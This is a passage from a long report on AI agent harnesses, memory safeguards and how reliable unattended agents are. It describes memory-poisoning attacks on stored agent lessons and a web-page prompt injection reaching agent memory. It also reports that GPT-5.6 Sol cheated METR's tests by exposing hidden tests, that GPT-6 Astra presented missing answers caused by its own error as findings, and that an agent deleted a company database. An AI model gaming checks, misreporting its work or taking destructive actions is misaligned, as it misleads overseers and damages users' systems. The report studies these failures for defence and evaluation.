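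GPT-5.5 may still carry some risk. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, its 103 scenarios without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. Both layers also depend on a model to recognise a rule when the user states it and to find it again later, so a rule that the model never stores gets neither a reminder nor a check. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this remaining risk, and by their theorem, even a small constant risk eventually leads to a violation.

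### Stored mistakes that later runs reuse

Memory can also preserve errors. Some agents turn records of past runs into short lessons and retrieve the relevant ones for each new task. Suppose an agent draws a lesson from a stored note that wrongly describes routine cleanup as clearing the whole workspace. Later, a user asks it to delete the temporary files but keep the project files. The agent retrieves the lesson and deletes project files too.

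This example comes from *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter for such lessons. A lesson can be harmful in one task and useful in another, so reading the text isn't always enough to judge it. To find out what a lesson does, the researchers restored an agent to the moment before it would have used the lesson, then ran the task twice, once with the original lesson and once with its instructions rewritten as neutral text. Everything else was the same at the start.

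Let $A$ be 1 if an attacker's goal succeeded in a run and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be 1 if the agent completed the user's task. The researchers labelled a lesson as risky in either of two cases:

$$A_{\text{original}} > A_{\text{neutral}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad U_{\text{neutral}} > U_{\text{original}}$$

The first means that the attack succeeded only with the original lesson, and the second means that the agent could do its job only without that lesson. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so a single pair of runs can mislead, but repeating the pair reduces this problem.

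The researchers then trained a predictor on these labels. The predictor reads the lesson and a graph that links the lesson to the past actions it came from, their results, the files they touched and the current task. When an agent retrieves a lesson, ExpGuard estimates both risks before the agent sees it. If either risk is too high, a model rewrites the lesson and the predictor checks it again. If repeated rewriting doesn't help, ExpGuard withholds the lesson.

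In tests on three benchmarks with three agent models, ExpGuard detected 69.2% to 75.8% of risky lessons when its threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples to judge from, detected 41% to 49% at the same false-alarm rate.

The links to past events contributed to this result. On one benchmark, the full system scored 0.714 for average precision, which measures how well a filter ranks risky lessons above harmless ones. A version with shuffled links scored 0.665, and one that read only the text scored 0.607.

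False alarms are still common, because most lessons are harmless. Only about 7% to 16% of the lessons in these tests were risky. At 7%, roughly two out of three lessons that ExpGuard flagged would have been harmless. Deleting them all would throw away a lot of useful experience, which is a good reason to try repairing suspicious lessons first.

The researchers also tested the whole system against three kinds of attack on an agent's memory. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 45% to 72% of runs, depending on the attack and the benchmark, and agents completed 19% to 44% of legitimate tasks. With ExpGuard, the attacks succeeded in 9% to 27% of runs, and agents completed 60% to 71% of legitimate tasks. Because these tests used planted lessons, they don't show how often an agent's unintentional mistakes turn into harmful lessons, or how many of those ExpGuard would catch in everyday use.

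A simpler precaution is to limit what the agent can write. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of notes for developers, warns that memory stores on Anthropic's platform are writable by default. A malicious instruction on a web page could therefore end up in memory, and the agent would trust it in later sessions. The notes recommend read-only access for any store that the agent doesn't need to change. For other stores, developers can have a person review the updates that dreaming proposes, but the agent's own edits during a session still take effect immediately.

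## Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

Engineers often add a part to a harness because a particular model keeps making the same mistake. If the next model doesn't make it, the part adds overhead without any benefit. Some researchers expect most scaffolding to become obsolete in this way. They cite the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built ones. Others argue that permissions, undo and outside checks deal with problems that no amount of reasoning inside the model can solve.

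### Parts that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's application-building harness has a planning agent, a coding agent and a testing agent. Its developer removed parts as new models came out, starting with the context resets. The resets had kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending tasks too early as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 rarely had that problem, which made the resets "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

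The harness also made the coding agent build one feature at a time, with a test after each. The developer dropped this rule with Opus 4.6, which then worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The testing agent checked the work only after each full build and still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't capture sound.

Anthropic concludes that a testing agent is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably alone. Each new model can reliably do more alone, so a tester that was essential for one model can be a waste of money for the next. Anthropic kept the planner because the coding agent built fewer features without it.

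This account covers only a few runs. In the main comparison, with Opus 4.5, a single agent built a game that didn't respond to the player's input, while the full harness built a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. An early attempt to remove most of the harness's parts at once made the results worse, and the developer couldn't tell which parts had mattered.

Other jobs have moved from the harness into the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter its tool results. With compaction, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on the same test however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the rise to better choices about what to remember, although the newer models may also be better at research.

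Training can speed up this transfer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trains a model to imitate another model of the same size working with a harness. One strategy it studies is backtracking, in which the system abandons a bad line of work and returns to an earlier point. The trained model may need more reasoning steps than the original, because it also has to do the harness's work.

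### Plain loops against elaborate harnesses

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested the "bitter lesson" view under controlled conditions. Their agents did machine-learning tasks from MLE-bench, which compares each result with a leaderboard of human entries. They kept the hardware, the time limit and the model the same (usually the open model GLM 5.2) and changed one part of the harness at a time:

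1. They compared a model that could only write scripts for the harness to run with one that could read files, run code and debug for itself. Direct access made the largest difference in the whole study.
2. They tried four strategies for choosing which earlier attempt to improve. No strategy was significantly better than another.
3. They removed the search strategy and let one agent work for 24 hours, with a short prompt to continue whenever it stopped. This version, Malena, won medals at a significantly higher rate than all four strategies.
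4. They added more agents, which brought no significant gain. On a set of 14 tasks, Malena won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% with subagents, and 33.3% with three parallel agents that could message each other.

Malena also matched or beat four published harnesses with every leading model in the study. One of the four had a higher average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the difference was within the margin of error. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training models to work as coding agents replaces much of what harness designers used to build by hand.

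The study is good evidence against elaborate search and teams of agents, at least for this kind of work. It doesn't test permissions or recovery from side effects, because a bad attempt on these tasks only wastes time. Malena is also more than a bare loop, since its harness keeps the agent going, runs jobs in the background and reports how much time is left.

METR (2026) found much the same on its own tasks when it compared the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex with two general ones, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results, while Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one its raters prefer. METR resampled the results to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them, but the difference wasn't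 statistically significant.

Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, even though no user was present to reply. METR also had to modify both products to retry timed-out requests automatically, so the comparison doesn't show how agents perform without error handling.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, got a very different result. Starace gave five models research questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and ran each model in a simple loop, in a harness that writes a plan before acting, and in one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness.

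The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points. After a failed tool call on a harder question, agents in the simple loop reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 51% and 57% in the two structured harnesses.

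Some of the difference probably comes from the tools. The simple loop had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual. The study shows that a strong model can do badly in a simple harness, but not that the missing structure was the reason.

### Changing the harness or changing the model

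In most comparisons that vary both the model and the harness, the model matters more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites results from *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across its benchmarks, the range of model effects is 5.2 times that of harness effects.

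*DeltaScience* (2026) found the reverse on scientific problems. Moving HY4 to a different harness raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by 5.1 or 6.0 points. One of those model changes was only between HY4 and its Flash version. These ratios depend heavily on which models and harnesses researchers choose, and a test with twelve models is more likely to include extremes than one with five harnesses.

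A single ratio also doesn't show how well a model suits its harness. In WeaveBench results reprinted in *LongHorizon-Harness*, Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 13.2% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 completed 14.9% in Claude Code and 35.1% in Codex. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark.

Token use can vary far more than scores. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites a test in which one model used 139 times as many tokens in its worst harness as in its best, on a single version-control task.

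In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones. The best harness raised a model's score from 0.489 to 0.912. Harnesses helped most when the weaker model made many correctable errors. Stronger target models had less to gain, and a harness could also change answers that were already right.

### What Forge adds to small and large models

*Forge* (Zambelli, 2026) is an open-source layer that checks a model's tool calls and helps it recover from mistakes. Zambelli argues that the reliability gap between small local models and leading commercial ones comes mainly from the surrounding software. If a model replies with text when it should call a tool, Forge tells it to call one. If the model tries to analyse sales figures before fetching them, Forge blocks the call and names the missing step. It can also repair badly formatted calls and compact the history.

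The table combines results from Zambelli's launch post and the package page for *forge*. The small model has 8 billion parameters.

| Tests | Model | Without Forge | With Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Small model | About 53% | 99.3% |
| Original | Claude Sonnet | 87.2% | 100% |
| Newer, 26 scenarios | Small model | Below 10% | 84% |
| Newer, 26 scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 98% |

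Sonnet gained 13 points on each set of tests, far less than the small model, but its failure rate fell from 12.8% to zero on the original tests and from 15% to 2% on the newer ones. Gains in percentage points have to shrink as success rates approach 100%, even if a measure prevents most of the remaining failures. The share of failures prevented is therefore more useful for a task that has to work nearly every time.

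Zambelli also switched off Forge's parts one at a time. Without the reminders to try again, scores fell by 24 to 49 points, and without error recovery they fell by about 10. Enforcing the order of steps helped only models that tended to get the order wrong. Neither compaction nor repairing badly formatted calls had a significant effect, though the tasks were probably too short to need much compaction.

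The tests are narrow. They start with two-step workflows, and the harder ones add dead ends and misleading names. Zambelli, who wrote Forge, also wrote the tests and describes them as a stress test of the recovery loop, not a measure of how well an agent does a whole job.

The baseline also seems unusually weak. Without Forge's retry mechanism, every model, including the commercial ones, scored zero on recovering from errors. Zambelli attributes this to the architecture rather than the models' ability, which suggests that the models never got a chance to respond to the errors. A harness like Codex already returns error messages to the model, so adding Forge to it would probably help less.

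The software that runs a model can matter even more than the guardrails. The same 12-billion-parameter model scored 7% with one such program and 83% with another. Zambelli suspects the first program's template for tool calls was broken. If so, more training might not have helped.

### Problems that a better model still has

Lost confirmations are one such problem. Li proved that checking alone can't rule out duplicates when a request may stay in progress for an unknown time, and the proof applies to any model, however capable.

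Missing authority is a similar problem. An agent can't tell from a database whether its owner wants it deleted. It can ask, and better models may ask more often, but how often an agent asks also depends on the harness. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with missing information and found that the rate of clarification requests varied more between harnesses than between models. Almost all of the variation between harnesses came from one, NullClaw, so the result may not hold more widely.

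*Agent Harness Design* points out that a model won't necessarily recognize an application's security boundary. If the agent does everything through a general command line, the harness receives only a line of text for each action. Anthropic therefore recommends separate tools for actions that are hard to reverse, with fields the harness can check and a step where the user confirms the action. A file-editing tool can also block writes to a file that has changed since the agent last read it.

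Crashes are also outside the model's control. Anthropic first ran the harness (the loop that calls the model), the working files and the session record in one container, an isolated computing environment. If the container failed, the session was lost, however capable the model was. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the later design, which stores the record outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the record and continues from the last event. The record also keeps the full history after compaction, so the harness can retrieve details that the summary left out.

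Models may take over some of these measures. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model checks whether each command is safe, which reduces the need for separate tools. Anthropic recommends this mode only when the user trusts the general direction of the task, and says separate tools may still be worthwhile for high-stakes actions.

Greater ability can also weaken a guardrail. A common precaution is to give the agent an access token with narrow permissions, but *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that this assumes the model can't do much with a limited token. Anthropic therefore keeps tokens out of the environment where the model's code runs. A separate program takes each request from the agent, fetches the token from a secure store and contacts the outside service. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database couldn't have picked up a stray token if the company had kept all its tokens behind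 such a program.

### Which measures are likely to last

The measures fall into three groups, although the evidence for their placement varies.

| Measure | Effect of stronger models and wider use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Models absorb it | Measurement: Anthropic's tests of successive models |
| Hand-built search and teams of agents | Models absorb it | Measurement: controlled tests on machine-learning tasks; Starace's results conflict |
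| Reminders to call a tool | Models partly absorb it | Measurement: smaller point gains for Sonnet with Forge as a whole |
| Returning errors to the model | Keeps its value | Measurement: Forge's results without error recovery |
| Idempotency keys | Keeps its value | Measurement and proof: Li's study |
| Session record outside the harness | Keeps its value | Argument: no model can prevent its container from crashing |
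| Separate testing agent | Keeps its value on the hardest tasks | Mostly argument: a few runs at Anthropic |
| Safety rules stored outside the history | Grows with longer runs | Measurement: GPT-5.5 broke unrepeated rules far more often in long conversations |
| Limited permissions and protected tokens | Grows with more access | Argument |
| Undo periods and caps on total effects | Grows with more access and longer runs | Argument |

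Better models only partly remove the need for compaction. They are getting better at choosing what to keep, and larger context windows postpone the need to compact, but a long enough run still fills any window.

The argument for the third group is that agents may gain access faster than they gain reliability. Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions a day, a share $p$ of them are harmful, and each harmful action costs $c$ on average. A guardrail that stops a share $g$ of the harmful actions then saves

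$$g \times n \times p \times c$$

per day. With 1,000 actions, one harmful action in 10,000 and an average cost of $1,000, a guardrail that stops half of the harm saves $50 a day. Now suppose a new model makes a tenth as many harmful choices, so its owner lets it take 20,000 actions a day on systems where each mistake costs $5,000. The same guardrail saves $500 a day, although the model is ten times safer per action.

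The conclusion depends on those invented numbers. If the harm rate fell a hundredfold further while access stayed the same, the guardrail would save only $5 a day and might not be worth its false alarms. Most of the benchmarks in these comparisons can't show whether a guardrail is still worthwhile, because they measure completed tasks in isolated environments where a wrong deletion does no harm. That helps explain why the first group has been measured more than the claims about permissions and undo.

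## How reliable unattended agents are now

On METR's tests, the strongest agents complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human expert a working week. Inside OpenAI, agents working without help complete about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both results date from autumn 2026. They differ partly because the kind of work differs and partly because each organisation counts hours and successes in its own way.

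### How METR measures a time horizon

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

1. METR collected 170 tasks with automatic scoring. They included 66 single steps of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.
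3. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task had a graded score, it set the pass mark at human performance.
4. METR fitted the logistic curve described earlier to each agent's results.

On that curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and METR's average slope would complete 96% of one-hour tasks, 80% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of four-week tasks.

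These hours depend on who was timed doing the task. METR also tested agents on a small set of changes to its own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make those changes as the code's maintainers. The agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A 40-hour task on METR's scale therefore takes a capable newcomer 40 hours, while someone who knows the project might finish it in a day.

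*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much uncertainty in human completion times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages leave out the people who gave up.

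### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. When most tasks are too easy, a few hard ones determine the result. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

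Writing harder tasks is expensive, mostly because people have to attempt them to measure how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new results, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the figures for how long the tasks take humans are now mostly estimates. Citing The Information, Faisal puts the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week and says it doubles every 3.6 months.

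Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. In its original paper, METR found a doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about 3.4-fold a year, and projected that horizons would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the newer pace, they would grow from 40 hours to 167 in a little over seven months. Progress has also been faster than more recent forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

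However, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with task length, so each doubling may not be an equal advance.

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work. If METR's 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours completes four out of five tasks that are about seven to ten hours long.

METR hasn't published a 99% horizon. For the same agent, it would be about 12 minutes on the logistic curve and 35 minutes on the half-life model. METR considered the data in its original study too limited even for a 95% horizon. To be 95% sure that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, METR would need to see it complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure. The original set had 97 tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours.

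### Weak judgement and cheating

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, but some of the new ones don't. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

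Models are improving at this kind of work too. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier. The bar is apparently lower than what METR would want to use. There are too few of these tasks to measure a trend, and the time a person spends is a poor way to measure them, since someone can spend a week on a bad research idea.

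Training is one likely cause, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to provide for code and mathematics but hard for choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work where answers are harder to check.

Automatic scoring can also mislead, because a model can pass without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its simple ReAct harness. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

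These runs are failures for someone who leaves an agent unattended, because the tests pass although the work isn't done. They are also a particularly bad kind of silent error, because the agent has defeated the check that should have exposed them.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported how the company's researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and estimated how often agents completed them without human intervention.

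The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates, not from OpenAI. The fit uses the geometric midpoint of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

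Within seven months, the success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of about five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months. The implied 80% horizon barely moved because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. This 80% figure is rough because it extrapolates from two points to tasks ten times shorter. Success rates measured on short tasks would give a better estimate.

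Success also fell less steeply with task length than a constant hazard would predict. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in the shorter band. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. The most likely reason is that each band mixes tasks the agents find easy with tasks they can hardly do.

The differences between types of work support this. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring mostly requires reading, and an agent may often be right to report that nothing is wrong. Serving code has to work with large existing systems, where a small mistake can break something else.

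A change in what researchers delegate can therefore look like a change in ability. Suppose half of the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, and the overall success rate is 52%. If researchers notice which tasks go well and raise the share of monitoring to three-quarters, the rate rises to 65.5% with the same agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead hand over harder problems, and the figures would then understate the improvement. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability for this reason.

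Agents also often need human help on longer jobs. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) cites an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so many of these tasks would probably take a person longer than those in the table.

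That earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The definition covers well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because the definition includes human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

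### Why the benchmark and workplace figures differ

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, using OpenAI's report and data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment, which agrees with the value in the table above.

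Naam compares these figures with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times too long. Naam also finds that the gap has grown since June.

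Naam responds to three objections, and each deserves some weight.

The ECI may be the wrong measure. The horizons in the comparison are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The horizon for the most capable model on 1 September is 26.7 hours at 80% success. By METR's usual ratio, that would imply a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, or about three or four working weeks, while METR's update puts recent models at about one working week. The gap remains even with METR's own result, because an 80% horizon of about eight hours is still 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

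Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but it hasn't published comparable data. Naam criticises it for making METR redact the most informative parts of a review of its internal progress. Anthropic's best model leads on paid freelance work by only a factor of two, as described below. A lead of that size wouldn't explain a thirtyfold gap or change the results at OpenAI and Google.

Some of the tasks may be impossible. A benchmark's designers can check that each task has a solution, but researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, so it would have no time horizon at any higher success rate. If the share were 15%, agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible tasks in OpenAI's two bands. Refitting the curve would then give an 80% horizon of a little over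 half an hour, which halves the gap.

Another part of the gap may come from whose working times the estimates describe. OpenAI's presumably refer to researchers who know the company's code, while METR's refer to skilled newcomers. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did in METR's own test, half an hour for an OpenAI researcher would be roughly three to ten hours on METR's scale, a range that includes METR's eight hours.

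These two adjustments could therefore account for the whole gap, but the 15% is an assumption, and the factor of 5 to 18 comes from only a few changes to one organisation's software. Messy work surely contributes too. METR's original study rated its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Faisal reports that OpenAI finds its models weaker on the tasks employees assign than on those in METR's original set.

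Naam is right about the practical consequence. A manager deciding whether an agent can take over a three-hour job from an experienced employee should expect a result closer to OpenAI's 46% than to the 90% or so predicted from METR's curve. The argument is weaker as a criticism of METR's trend, because a constant proportional error in the human times shifts every horizon by the same factor and does not change the doubling time.

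### Work that has to meet a professional standard

A third kind of evidence comes from asking people whether they would accept the finished work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on jobs its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to the model.

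Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues still consider every task failed, because they would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. They also suspect that the models met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones.

A person has to check an agent's work closely because the agent can report a false result without any tool raising an error. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Someone who read only the report would have been misled. The agent could have caught the mistake by opening a few of the empty answers.

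Epoch's staff now use Fable 5.1 to make basic charts. Epoch dropped that task from its tests because the model produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. The newest models haven't changed the overall result, though. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) applies a similar standard to a wider range of work. It tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

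That is a large rise for a test that gives no credit for partly finished work, and general claims that agents can't do professional jobs are now out of date. But 58.7% of projects still fall short, so a client who commissioned ten from an unattended agent would get about four acceptable ones and would have to work out which they were.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. The measure pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") does. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of completing task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

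$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Testers don't know $p_i$, so they run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out how often $k$ runs picked at random would all be successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^k of 20/56, or 36%, for $k=3$. The more familiar pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt. An unsupervised job that has to go right every time is better measured by pass^k.

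Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

| | One attempt | All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | At least one of 8 succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the second row is much easier to use unattended. A company can test it once on each type of task, assign it the types it handles correctly, and give the rest to people. The same testing wouldn't make the first agent safe to leave alone, because it can fail on any type of task.

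Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those figures are far out of date, but later tests with repeated runs show how agents' failures are distributed.

In METR's runs of GPT-5 near its 50% horizon, tasks were evenly split between those it always completed, those it always failed and those with mixed results. This pattern is closer to the second row than the first. If GPT-5 had about a 50% chance on each mixed task, its pass^8 would be 33%, compared with 0.4% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task. GPT-5 was therefore far more consistent than you could tell from its average success rate, but two-thirds of these tasks were still unsafe to leave to it.

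A few runs can make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will get through three runs without a failure 73% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, how predictable failures are, and how much harm they do. The paper tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so the size of the gap between ability and reliability may have changed, but it still can't be measured from an average success rate.

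Predictability may matter most to someone who wants to run an agent unattended. If an agent fails at a tenth of its tasks and reports each failure, a person has to step in only for that tenth, but if it reports every task as finished, a person has to check them all.

### What exact checking makes possible

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, their combined running time was 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

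None of the agents had to be as reliable as an agent that runs payroll, because their work was tested by a proof checker, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. An agent's confidence in a mistake doesn't affect the result. If the checker rejects an attempt, the agents lose only some computing time, since a false proof has no side effects.

Suppose, for simplicity, that 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof. At least one succeeds with probability

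$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

Given enough independent attempts, a method that fails 99.9% of the time is nearly certain to work at least once, so many attempts can make up for a low success rate when the check is exact. This isn't a model of OpenAI's run, because the real agents may well have shared partial results.

This approach would fail if the check were even slightly unreliable. About ten of the 10,000 attempted proofs would be correct. A judge that accepted all of those and only 1% of the wrong ones would pass about 110 proofs, 100 of them false. Language models are much less accurate when they judge agent work. When GPT-5.5 checked software runs for mistakes, it missed 18% of the flawed ones. At that rate, about 1,800 false proofs would pass.

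Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Confirming the statement takes far less work than checking the proof.

Few other jobs have a check this good. Even software tests, the nearest common equivalent, fall short of it. METR pointed out in 2026 that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench are not good enough for the real projects to adopt. There is no exact test for the design of a new evaluation, the clarity of a chart or a reply to an angry customer, so if 10,000 agents worked on one of these, someone would have to read the results.

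## What human checkpoints add and what can replace them

Few tasks have a check as exact as a proof checker, so many long runs still pause for a person, who can supply missing information, authorize an action, judge quality or stop the run. Software can partly fill each of these roles.

### What a person supplies

In an example from *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. The company has two employees called Sarah, and the payment tool also requires a reason. An automatic check blocks the payment and lists the two missing fields. After the user fills them in, another check searches the conversation for explicit approval, finds none and blocks the payment again. The checks can detect missing information or approval, but only the user can specify which Sarah should get the money and approve the payment.

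| What the person supplies | What software can do | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
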